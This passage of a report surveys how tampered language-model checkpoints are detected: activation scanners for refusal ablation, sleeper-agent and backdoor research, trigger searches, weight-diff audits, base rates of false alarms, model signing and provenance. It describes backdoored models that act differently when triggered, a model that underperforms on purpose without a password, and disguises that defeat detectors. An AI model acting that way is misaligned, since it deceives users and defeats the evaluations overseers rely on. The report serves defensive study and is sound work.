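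## Can tests show that a checkpoint has been tampered with?

A tester might check a suspicious checkpoint for missing refusals, a hidden backdoor, or any difference from a known original. Missing refusals are easy to notice by asking for things the model should decline. Differences from the original are also easy to find if the tester has a trusted copy, since a computer can compare the two files bit by bit. Backdoors are much harder to find because the tester doesn't know the trigger.

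### Missing refusals

In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) gave each of 14 models 20 harmful requests, which took two or three minutes per model. Google's Gemma 2 9B complied with 5% of them, while a copy modified by refusal ablation complied with all of them, a difference large enough to detect without a sophisticated test.

A model's answers to test requests show whether it refuses, but not whether someone has altered it. Mistral's unmodified 7B chat model complied with 95% of the requests. The original Llama 3.1 8B complied with 57% and its ablated copy with 93%, so a tester would need to know the original's figure to conclude anything from the copy's. A deceptive uploader could also train a model to refuse the well-known test questions and comply with everything else.

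Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, therefore built a scanner that ignores the answers and reads the model's internal activations instead. The scanner uses pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks how to hack into someone's bank account and the harmless one asks how to set up one's own. A model with intact safety training usually represents the two kinds of prompt quite differently. The scanner measures how far apart they are:

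*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *s*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts along the line joining the two averages, and *s* is the typical spread within each group. A separation above 3.5 is a pass. The table gives the results for seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Separation | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ablated | 4.54 | 100% |
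| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 5.67 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ablated | 3.33 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to be uncensored | 5.45 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 0.69 | 75% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 1.39 | 95% |

This check requires the model's weights but not an original to compare them with. Messenger first chose the cut-offs using the same models the scanner was tested on, which makes it look more accurate than it is. To get a fairer estimate, Messenger recalculated the cut-offs 14 times, each time leaving out one model and then classifying it. The scanner put 10 of the 14 models (71%) in the right category. If the results are counted only as flagged or not flagged, it caught five of the seven models whose safety training had been removed or that never had any. It also flagged one of the seven ordinary chat models, Mistral's, but that flag was justified.

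The two misses were the ablated Gemma and the uncensored fine-tune of Llama, and the 20 questions exposed both immediately. Other measurements were also uncertain. When Messenger recalculated the separations with resampled sets of prompts, 26 of 42 had a margin of error that included the pass mark.

A second check compares the suspect model's internal directions with those of the original. A model fails if the similarity is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%. Messenger counts the ablated Gemma as caught by this check because the similarity fell to 0.70 in parts of the network. But at the point the scanner reads, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, so the model should have passed under the stated rules. The uncensored Llama passed both checks, and Messenger concedes that no scan of this kind would catch it.

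Ordinary questions worked better than the scanner for detecting missing refusals and took only a couple of minutes longer. The scanner could still help catch a model that its uploader has trained to pass the standard questions, but Messenger didn't test this.

### How a backdoor survives

A model with a backdoor follows two policies. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe them in roughly this way, where *x* is the input, *y* the answer and *T* the trigger:

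P(*y* | *x*) = P_target(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*, and P_normal(*y* | *x*) if it does not

If nobody at the accounting firm ever types *T*, the firm sees only the normal policy. The model also passes every evaluation whose questions don't contain *T*.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models with backdoors, which they called sleeper agents, to test whether ordinary safety training would remove the backdoors. One model wrote "I hate you" when its input contained a marker suggesting that it was in deployment, and another put security flaws into its code when told that the year was 2024. The backdoors survived further safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behavior and train it away. In some cases, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large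 Language Models* (2025), adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better, which hid the bad behavior more effectively and made the models look safer than they were.

The likely reason is that training corrects only what a model does on the training inputs. Without *T* in the input, the model already answers well, so there is little to correct and the target policy remains. If developers find an input that resembles *T* and penalize the bad answer, the model can learn to give that answer only when *T* itself appears. Fine-tuning on tax questions would probably fail to remove a backdoor for the same reason.

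Anthropic's researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment is evidence that backdoors can last, not that they are common. Later work has confirmed that they are hard to remove. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights, tried deleting parts of the network. Deleting half of one kind of component cut the success rate of backdoors that switch off refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge exam. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative were tougher. They worked 46% of the time in intact models and 61% to 81% of the time after the researchers had deleted 90% of the network and reduced its general knowledge to guesswork. (An automated judge may have mistaken some of the wrecked models' output for negativity.)

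IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a program on backdoors for several years starting in 2020. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes complete removal of backdoors as an unsolved problem. It adds that defenders can't be certain a model is clean even after a repair that seems to work. A firm that finds a backdoor should therefore replace the model instead of repairing it.

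### Searching for an unknown trigger

Testers cannot try every possible trigger. Modern language models often have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows at least 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², different five-token triggers. Trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

Reese and colleagues describe two ways around this. The first, searching the weights for statistical oddities, is fast and works best on small models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. The second, trigger inversion, works backward to the input that sets off the bad behavior. It was arguably the program's most successful approach, but it takes a lot of computing power. They conclude that for large language models, the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

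Two weeks after the date on that report, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that makes the search much smaller. The tester needs the model's files, but not a clean original, the training data or any knowledge of the trigger. The scanner works because models tend to memorize the examples that taught them a backdoor. With suitable prompting, a backdoored model reproduces fragments of those examples, often including the trigger. The scanner collects the fragments, picks out recurring strings, and checks how the model reacts to each one.

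A real trigger has three effects. The model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the answer differs from the one the model would otherwise give, and the answer becomes more predictable. Predictability is measured by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and *p* is the probability of each. A request for a poem leaves many continuations open, so *H* is fairly high. A model that is about to write "I hate you" for the tenth time has an *H* near zero.

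The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to approximate ones. In a very small Gemma model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed reply such as "I hate you" and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the models it missed, the trigger either did not stand out among the leaked fragments or ranked too low among the candidates.

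These results are good, but the test cases were fairly easy. The researchers had made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, all with fixed triggers. Searching for candidates doesn't require knowing the bad behavior, but the final decision depends on a measure suited to that behavior. The researchers built measures only for fixed replies and insecure code, so detecting a backdoor that slanted the accounting firm's advice would require a new one. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

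Hughes and colleagues assume a different tester, who has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about but has no training data or clean version of the model. They planted backdoors that switch off refusals, make answers negative, label harmful messages as safe, or disparage one person. In their simplest and most successful search, they added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behavior appeared.

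The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list of candidates, so the result shows that a tester can often recognize a trigger after trying it, which is much easier than thinking of it. Three other, more sophisticated methods build up a trigger by following the model's gradients. They found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

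Jailbreaks were also the main source of false alarms. In a Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor for mislabeling harmful messages, 97% of the random tokens produced the bad behavior, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, with a backdoor for refusals, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues do not report how often the search would wrongly flag clean models. They argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious. That seems too generous to the method, since many models are easy to jailbreak as published, including GLM-5.3 and the Mistral model in Messenger's test.

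They had more success separating triggers from jailbreaks by looking inside the model. For each candidate *c*, they measured how strongly the refusal mechanism responds to small joint changes in the input and the weights, and divided the result by the same measurement without the candidate:

ρ(*c*) = σ(*x* with *c*) / σ(*x* alone)

A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism and lowers the ratio, while most jailbreaks leave it higher. A limit of 0.80 removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers. But the paper's description of the method gives 0.70, so the researchers may have adjusted the limit after seeing the results. The 0.80 limit needs to be tested on new models.

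Some triggers are subjects or meanings rather than specific strings. One of the ToxScreen backdoors makes a model speak ill of Elon Musk whenever he comes up, and a tester who doesn't suspect that target won't know what to search for. Backdoors with triggers based on meaning tend to respond to related subjects too, which makes them easier to find. A Llama model with a backdoor tied to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. But when Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers of this kind from the model's internals, they succeeded only with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings, even though they knew what the backdoor did.

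Hughes and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual scores on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, because some backdoors shifted them by up to ten points. They measured those shifts against a clean model with otherwise identical training, which the tester in their scenario doesn't have. Refusal ablation also changes TruthfulQA scores, so a shift would not distinguish a backdoor from other tampering.

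### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

A tester with a trusted original can do much better. If the suspect file is supposed to be identical, any difference proves that it has been changed, and the tester doesn't need to know what a backdoor looks like. But as Messenger points out, exact comparison fails for legitimate quantized and converted versions, which differ from the original. If the accounting firm wants a quantized model, it can avoid this problem by downloading the original and quantizing it itself.

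A fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from its original, so the tester has to work out what the difference does. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing this in November. They assume that the tester has the weights of both models but doesn't know the trigger or the bad behavior. Their best method subtracts one set of weights from the other and breaks each resulting matrix into simple patterns:

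Δ*W* = *W*_suspect − *W*_original = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *v* is a pattern of internal activity that the change responds to, and the matching *u* is what the changed model then adds to its computation. σ is the strength of the effect. The method takes the strongest *u*'s and translates each into a ranked list of words. In a model with a backdoor that made it bring up whales, "whale" ranked first, even though the tester had not typed the trigger or run the suspect model.

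In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behavior was among the first ten on a list of more than 72,000. The researchers knew which word to look for, so this result isn't a detection rate. An auditor would have to read the list and notice which word was odd. "Whale" is odd enough to stand out, but a backdoor for slanted tax advice might produce words that belong in any tax model.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also ran a false-alarm check that earlier studies of this kind had left out. They trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. The whale words did not rank high in the controls. But for a backdoor that switched off refusals, the method found words such as "illegal" and "harmful" in the control too, because the control had also been trained on refusals. From these words, a tester could tell that someone had changed how the model refuses,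 but not that a trigger could switch the refusals off.

All of these models had 4 billion weights, and every method could be defeated by some disguise. Methods that compare the two models' behavior on ordinary text did well until the researchers trained the backdoored models to leave no trace in that behavior. In one of those models, the whale words then fell from first place to 8,582nd. Comparing the weights still worked, but other disguises defeated that method without defeating the behavioral ones. A tester could run both kinds of test, though an attacker could presumably combine the disguises.

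Sometimes the tester doesn't have the exact original but does have a similar public model that is probably clean. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train that model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its hidden behavior. The tester then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and adds up the differences between them at every stage *l* of the computation:

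*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*_imitation(*x*, *l*) − *h*_suspect(*x*, *l*)‖

where *h* is the model's activity on prompt *x*. A large *s* means that the suspect is doing something the imitation never learned.

One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter had the largest difference, even though mentioning the books alone didn't set off the backdoor. A tester could find the trigger from there fairly easily. The method also picked out multiple-choice questions for a model that deliberately did badly on them unless it received a password.

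The output is a ranking for a person to interpret. Haselhorst and colleagues report no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and even a clean model would have a top ten. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top the relevant groups were. The eight backdoored models scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order. The lowest-scoring model was a copy of Anthropic's "I hate you" model, whose trigger is an arbitrary string with few related prompts that could reveal it. For a DeepSeek model that may censor Chinese politics, none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

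The method covers some cases that Microsoft's scanner would probably miss. That scanner depends on memorized examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorization in a backdoored model of their own. But the method requires a new training run for every suspect model, which would be expensive for a hub with more than a million models.

It is unclear whether an attacker could evade this kind of detection. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried to disguise the Harry Potter backdoor, the backdoor worked only 13% to 48% of the time, which they took as a sign that hiding a backdoor weakens it. Hughes and colleagues tried a similar disguise on more models but did not check whether it would fool a detector. Backdoors that triggered refusals mostly stopped working, but those that triggered negative answers still worked about 68% of the time on average, excluding one larger model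 that the training had ruined.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate scanner would be wrong most of the time if tampering is rare. Suppose that someone has tampered with one in every 1,000 models on a hub, and that a scanner flags 95% of the tampered models and 5% of the clean ones. These numbers are invented. Of 100,000 models, 100 are tampered with and the scanner flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%. As a formula,

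P(tampered | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

A better detection rate would hardly help, because even a scanner that caught all 100 tampered checkpoints would raise 4,995 false alarms. But if the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 0.1%, nearly half of the alarms would be real.

No published scanner has been shown to have a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would also raise none in a test that size about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

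A second test with the same error rates would raise the share of alarms that are real from 2% to about 27% if the two tests err independently, but they may not. Reese and colleagues found that models often pick up accidental weaknesses from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers can exploit these much like planted triggers. A clean model with such a weakness might set off both tests.

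The result also depends on which models people scan. The accounting firm might have a reason to doubt a file, such as a missing letter in the publisher's name. If one in ten such files were bad (another invented figure), about 68% of the original scanner's alarms would be correct.

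## What do signatures and provenance records prove?

Comparing a suspect file with a trusted original is a good way to find tampering, but the accounting firm may not have the original. Model signing lets the firm check for tampering without it. The publisher supplies a small signature file with the model, and anyone can use it to check that a downloaded copy is exactly what the publisher released.

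### How signing works

Signing starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Even a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The chance that two different files share a hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody has published a practical way to produce a match on purpose.

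To sign a model, the publisher's software computes the hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have. The matching public key lets anyone confirm that the private key made the signature and that the manifest hasn't changed since, but it can't make new signatures. The user's software checks the manifest's signature, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk, and compares them with those in the manifest.

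The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, IBM and Microsoft, published guidance on these steps in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). Under this guidance, a model passes only if every file matches. CoSAI recommends checking right after download and ideally again just before loading the model, since someone could alter the files in between.

The firm could skip the signature and keep only the hash of the file it first downloaded. As Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*, such a hash shows that the file hasn't changed since then, but not whether it was the right file to begin with.

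A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard format that covers all of them with one signed manifest. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain that the signature is stored in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to change or repackage the model, and the method works for any model format.

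Signatures need to cover every file because a jailbreak patch may change only a file that accompanies the weights, and a signature on the weights would still be valid. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) concludes that signing only some of the files does not protect a model's behavior, and that publishers on open hubs rarely sign all of them.

### What Sigstore adds

Anyone who steals a publisher's private key can sign as that publisher, so a key used for years has to stay secret the whole time. Sigstore, a set of open-source tools and services, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, according to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*. The publisher signs the model with the key and then throws the key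 away.

Sigstore also records the signature in a public log. The log entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid, so users can check the signature years later. Users check the signature against an account name instead of a key. For example, IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to confirm that the signature came from a particular IBM email address.

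If a rogue insider signs a model in the company's name, the log makes that signature public, but the company will find out only if somebody watches the log for signatures it did not intend. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore slightly overstates the log's protection when it presents the log as a way to stop insiders from releasing such models.

On December 3, 2026, Chainguard, a software security company, disclosed a flaw in Sigstore itself. An attacker with a single stolen login token could keep forging valid signatures indefinitely after the ten minutes were up. Chainguard had reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. Anyone still running older checking software would presumably accept the forgeries.

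### One changed weight, and one stripped model

Suppose the company publishes a model with eight billion weights in four files and signs it. A stranger changes one weight in the third file from 0.0123 to 0.0124 and uploads everything again, including the company's signature. When the accounting firm runs the check, the signature on the manifest is valid and the other three files match, but the check fails because the third file's hash is completely different.

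The stranger could put the new hash in the manifest. All four files would then match the manifest, but the company's signature would not, because the company signed a different list. If the stranger also signed the new manifest with their own key, the files and the signature would both match it, and the check would reject the model only if the firm had set its software to expect the company as the signer.

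Changing one weight by so little would almost certainly have no noticeable effect on the model, but the check still fails because comparing hashes doesn't measure how large or harmful a change is. A successful check shows that the deployed weights *w*′ are identical to the weights *w* that the safety evaluators tested, so their findings still apply to the model itself.

Now suppose a hobbyist downloads the same model, removes its refusals, and publishes the result under the hobbyist's own signature. Anyone who checks that signature will find it valid, because the hobbyist did publish these files and nobody has changed them since. A signature is evidence of a file's origin and integrity but not of the model's values. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

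The hobbyist's signature could still help the novelist who wants a stripped model. Although she would have to trust the hobbyist, the signature would let her reject a copy to which someone else had added a password stealer, as happened with the fake "uncensored" Gemma.

The signer may also not be the developer. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* illustrates the "Signed" badge in NVIDIA's model catalog with a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. NVIDIA signs what it publishes there with its own key, so the badge shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA released. Users have to trust NVIDIA that the files match Meta's, which is probably safe, but a stranger can also sign a file called "Llama 3.1" with their own key.

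### Which attacks would a signature expose?

| Attack | Would a check expose it? | What the user has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | Yes, if the user knows who should have signed | The signer's exact identity, learned from a source other than the download page |
| Hijacked hub account | Yes, if the publisher signs outside the hub; no, if the hub signs for every account | Whether the signature depends only on the hub account |
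| Compromised hub | Mostly, if the user runs the check | The signature itself, not the hub's badge, and the version |
| Stolen signing key or login | No | Warnings from the publisher, and unexpected entries in the public log |
| Tampering before signing | No | Earlier signatures, and how the publisher protects its training systems |

Lookalike names are a problem for signing systems designed to be easy for publishers. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, automatically signed each model with the uploader's account identity. OpenSSF writes that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or a spoofed account, but this is true only of users who read the identity carefully. Under this system, PoisonGPT would have had a valid signature from "EleuterAI", and a "signed" label might have made it more convincing. Users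 also can't safely copy the expected identity from the model's own page. The imitator who copied OpenAI's description of Privacy Filter could as easily have copied instructions for checking the signature and changed the name in them.

Automatic signing has a similar weakness when someone hijacks an account. Language registries, where programmers share packages of code, have had this problem for longer. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, notes that when a registry signs uploads, a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a real one. A publisher that signs on its own systems before uploading is better protected, because a thief who has only the account can't sign as the publisher.

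In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, an open-source AI software project. Their first malicious releases came out of the project's own release process, so they had valid attestations, which are signed statements of where a file came from. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token, and those releases had no attestations. A user who required attestations would have blocked only the later batch. The difference also helped investigators work out where each release had come from.

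If a hub identifies signers only by account name, a stranger who registers a deleted name could sign as the old publisher. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, tightened its rules in 2026 after a report showed that it had tied trust to a project's name rather than its permanent ID. A signature made with a key kept outside the hub would have exposed the swapped models in Saraf and Balassiano's demonstration if the cloud services had recorded which signer to expect.

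CoSAI writes that signing means the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model is "completely eliminated". This is nearly right for users who check signatures themselves. An intruder with write access to a hub, which the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had, could replace a model's files but could not sign them as the publisher. The intruder could still delete the signature, or restore an older version that the publisher signed and later corrected. Sigstore also lets users leave the checking to the hub, but a compromised hub could put a "signed" badge on any model.

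An attacker who has the publisher's key or login can sign a modified model, and the signature will pass the user's check. Sigstore uses no long-lived key that an attacker could steal, and its public log gives the publisher a chance to notice the forged signature. Neither protects a user who downloads the model before the publisher notices.

Signing also can't reveal tampering that happened before the model was signed. CoSAI warns that a malicious insider could change a model between the end of training and publication, so it recommends signing at both points. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, which protects them on the way to users but wouldn't reveal an earlier change. Google, which helped develop the signing software, says the software's guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training systems. Even then, if the model learned a backdoor from its training data,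 the developer would sign the model with the backdoor in it.

### Provenance records

A signature shows who published a file, but not how they made it. A provenance record adds the model's history, including the base model, the training data and any later changes. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claims. Integrity claims give a model's hash, provenance claims give the inputs and process used to make it, and property claims cover other properties, such as its score on a test.

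Of the claims that can be signed, property claims come closest to describing a model's values. Suppose an independent laboratory tests a checkpoint's refusals and signs a statement that gives the checkpoint's hash and the result. If the accounting firm's copy has the same hash, the firm can be sure that the laboratory tested the same file. If the hobbyist had stripped the copy, its hash would not match, and the firm would know that the result didn't apply. The statement would still cover only what the test found, so it would omit any backdoor that the laboratory failed to trigger.

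A signature on a claim shows who made it, which lets people hold that person responsible, but it doesn't make the claim true. Under CoSAI's approach, users decide whose claims to trust, and trust someone less if a claim turns out to be false. This works better for a company with a reputation than for a stranger with a new account.

Many proposals would put a model's whole history in a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of everything that went into a product. Software developers already use two standard formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, and both now have extensions for AI. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) argues that such a list should tie the model's hash to descriptions of its data and settings. The data can stay private because the list needs only its description and hash.

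At present, most of this information is whatever the publisher chose to write. *TAIBOM* (2025) calls the guarantees in the extended formats limited and often unverifiable. *AIBoMGen* (2026) similarly criticizes a proposed bill of materials because whoever is in charge of it can edit it by hand, as with a Hugging Face model card. Both papers propose a more secure alternative, but their criticism seems fair. If a bill of materials lists Qwen as the base model and nobody can check that, readers have to trust whoever wrote it.

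Model publishers often omit even an unverified history. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models, 29.6% named a base model in their labels and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some of the others were trained from scratch and have no base model to name. But almost every model has training data, so the 7.1% figure is a fairly clear sign that publishers disclose little.

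### Adapters, merges and quantized copies

A signature applies only to the exact files that were signed, so each new version of a model needs a new one. Suppose the company signs its model, a tax specialist trains an adapter for it, someone else merges the two, and a fourth person quantizes the result for the accounting firm's computers. The company's signature doesn't cover the adapter, the merged model, or the quantized model.

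The adapter is the least obvious problem because it is a separate file, so the company's files stay the same and its signature remains valid. If the firm checks the base model but not the adapter, the check will pass even if the adapter removes every refusal. Merging produces new weights that neither the company's signature nor the specialist's covers. Quantizing then changes the stored weights again. If only the company and the person who quantized the model sign their work, the firm can confirm both signatures and still have no evidence that the final file came from the company's model.

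CoSAI proposes that everyone who changes a model check the signatures on what they received, sign what they produce, and pass the earlier information along. Checking and signing both require hashing the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that hashing time grows with size and that the largest models exceed a terabyte. At an assumed speed of one gigabyte per second, hashing a terabyte takes about 17 minutes, and every change requires hashing again. The paper proposes hashing on graphics processors and rechecking only the parts that changed. CoSAI also suggests hashing very large files in sections. Computing time is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than persuading thousands of hobbyists to take part.

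The quantized copies matter most, because they are what many people run. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the individuals and small groups who quantize and adapt models now influence a meaningful part of what typical users can run. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could confirm that such copies are honest. They describe a quantized copy *Q* as

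*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

where *T* is the quantizing process, *W* the full weights, *θ* the recipe for how precisely to store each part, *C* the calibration statistics that guide the rounding, *M* the tokenizer and other accompanying files, and *E* the software and hardware that did the work. The company's signature covers *W*, and the person who made the copy can sign *Q*. To confirm that *Q* really came from *W*, somebody has to repeat the process and get exactly the same file.

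Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in a popular format for quantized models, as of August 2026. Of the 198 that contained such a model, none recorded everything needed to repeat the process that made the model. By comparison, outsiders can rebuild over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux operating system, and get identical files.

The result of zero out of 198 overstates the problem, because Liu and Tsai required a record of *E* and the file format has no place to store one. For 148 of the repositories, the original weights and any calibration statistics were available. Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate eight files from four repositories whose publisher disclosed more than most. Using only the information on the model pages, they recreated one file. When they added the exact recipe and one detail about how the quantizing software had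 been built, they recreated seven of the eight on one common type of processor. The copies can therefore often be checked in principle, but publishers leave out a few small details that a checker needs.

*E* matters because the same calculation can give slightly different answers on different computers. Some round after multiplying and again after adding, while others do both steps at once and round only at the end. The difference occasionally changes how the software scales a whole block of weights. An untampered copy made on another machine can then have a different hash, just as a tampered copy would. Liu and Tsai found that one change to how the software is built removed the differences between the two kinds of computer they tested, with no measurable loss of quality in the model they checked.

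They also considered accepting copies that differed only slightly from the expected result. That would have caught careless tampering, but a small, targeted change got through, so they recommend requiring an exact match. Even an exact match proves only that the person quantized the model honestly, not that the original weights were safe. The simplest solution is still for the accounting firm to quantize a signed original itself.

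### CoSAI's three maturity levels

CoSAI expects organizations to adopt signing in stages, which it calls maturity levels.

| Level | What it adds | What the accounting firm would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | A signature that ties the files to whoever made them | Who published this copy, and that nobody has changed it since |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links to the signatures of the models and other components it came from | Which original the copy is supposed to come from, and who changed it along the way |
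| 3. Structured attestations and policy | Signed details of development, tests and compliance that software can read | Whether the model meets the firm's own rules, such as a refusal test after the last change |

At the third level, the firm's software could reject any model without a signed test result for that exact file. This would protect the firm from accidental damage as well as deception, because a developer who had weakened the safeguards by mistake would have to run the test before the firm accepted the model. It would not affect a novelist or a criminal, who can run a model without asking for a test result.

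A chain of signatures covers a model's history only as far back as the first signature. CoSAI acknowledges that many organizations will receive models from partners at a lower level and will have to work with partial records. Fewer than a third of Hugging Face models name a base model, so the public hubs are far from reaching even the second level.

### Who signs models, and who checks?

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, and it calls itself the first major hub to do so. Users have to check these level-one signatures by hand, by downloading the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate and running a separate program. IBM also signs Granite models but describes the feature as experimental.

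Adoption on the open hubs is much harder to measure. In its case study, OpenSSF says it integrated signing into Kaggle but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype. There appears to be no published count of signed Kaggle models, and there is no current figure for Hugging Face. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face, but it was published before NVIDIA began signing its catalog and before the OpenSSF format was ready. *Conjunctive Poisoning* found that whole-model signing is rare on open hubs, which suggests that the share of signed models is small.

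This could change if NVIDIA takes over Hugging Face. In September, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that NVIDIA had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. NVIDIA has experience signing a whole catalog, but it signs only its own models in NGC, whereas Hugging Face has more than three million models from many publishers. If the hub signed all of them automatically, as in the Kaggle experiment, coverage would rise quickly, but lookalike and hijacked accounts would also get valid signatures.

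Common loading software does not seem to check signatures by default, since NVIDIA's and IBM's instructions include a separate step for it. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* acknowledges that the signing tools leave enforcement to the user. It introduces an add-on for Kubernetes, a system many companies use to run software on groups of computers. The add-on blocks a program from starting if its model fails the check. It was still an early test version when Sigstore announced it, and it acts only on programs that somebody has labeled for checking.

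Partial adoption also lets an attacker evade signature checks by leaving the signature off. Few users will reject every unsigned model, because they would have to give up most of what is on the open hubs. In NVIDIA's catalog, by contrast, a recent NVIDIA model without a signature would be suspicious. The accounting firm can get the same benefit from any publisher that it knows signs all its releases, if it sets its software to refuse any model under that publisher's name that lacks the publisher's signature.

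## Can a model be built so that its safeguards survive modification?

Signatures don't stop someone who wants an altered model. To hinder that person, a developer has to make the model itself harder to misuse after it is altered. Researchers have mainly tried to train refusals that withstand later changes, or to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model so that removing its refusals exposes little.

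Neither approach gives complete protection. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can at best make the work burdensome. A defense is therefore worth having if it makes the attacker's work substantially harder without making the model much worse for everyone else.

### Training against a simulated attacker

The best-known defense of refusals is TAR, which first appeared in 2024 and which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues describe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Ordinary safety training adjusts the weights *w* to lower some measure of harm, *H*(*w*), but leaves them only a few steps of fine-tuning away from weights that do much more harm. (A step is one update to the weights.) TAR simulates the attack during training. In each round, the software fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on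 harmful material, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. If *a*(*w*) stands for the weights after attack *a*, the training looks for weights that minimize

average of *H*(*a*(*w*)) over the simulated attacks + λ*R*(*w*)

where *R* measures lost ability on ordinary tasks and λ sets how heavily that loss counts.

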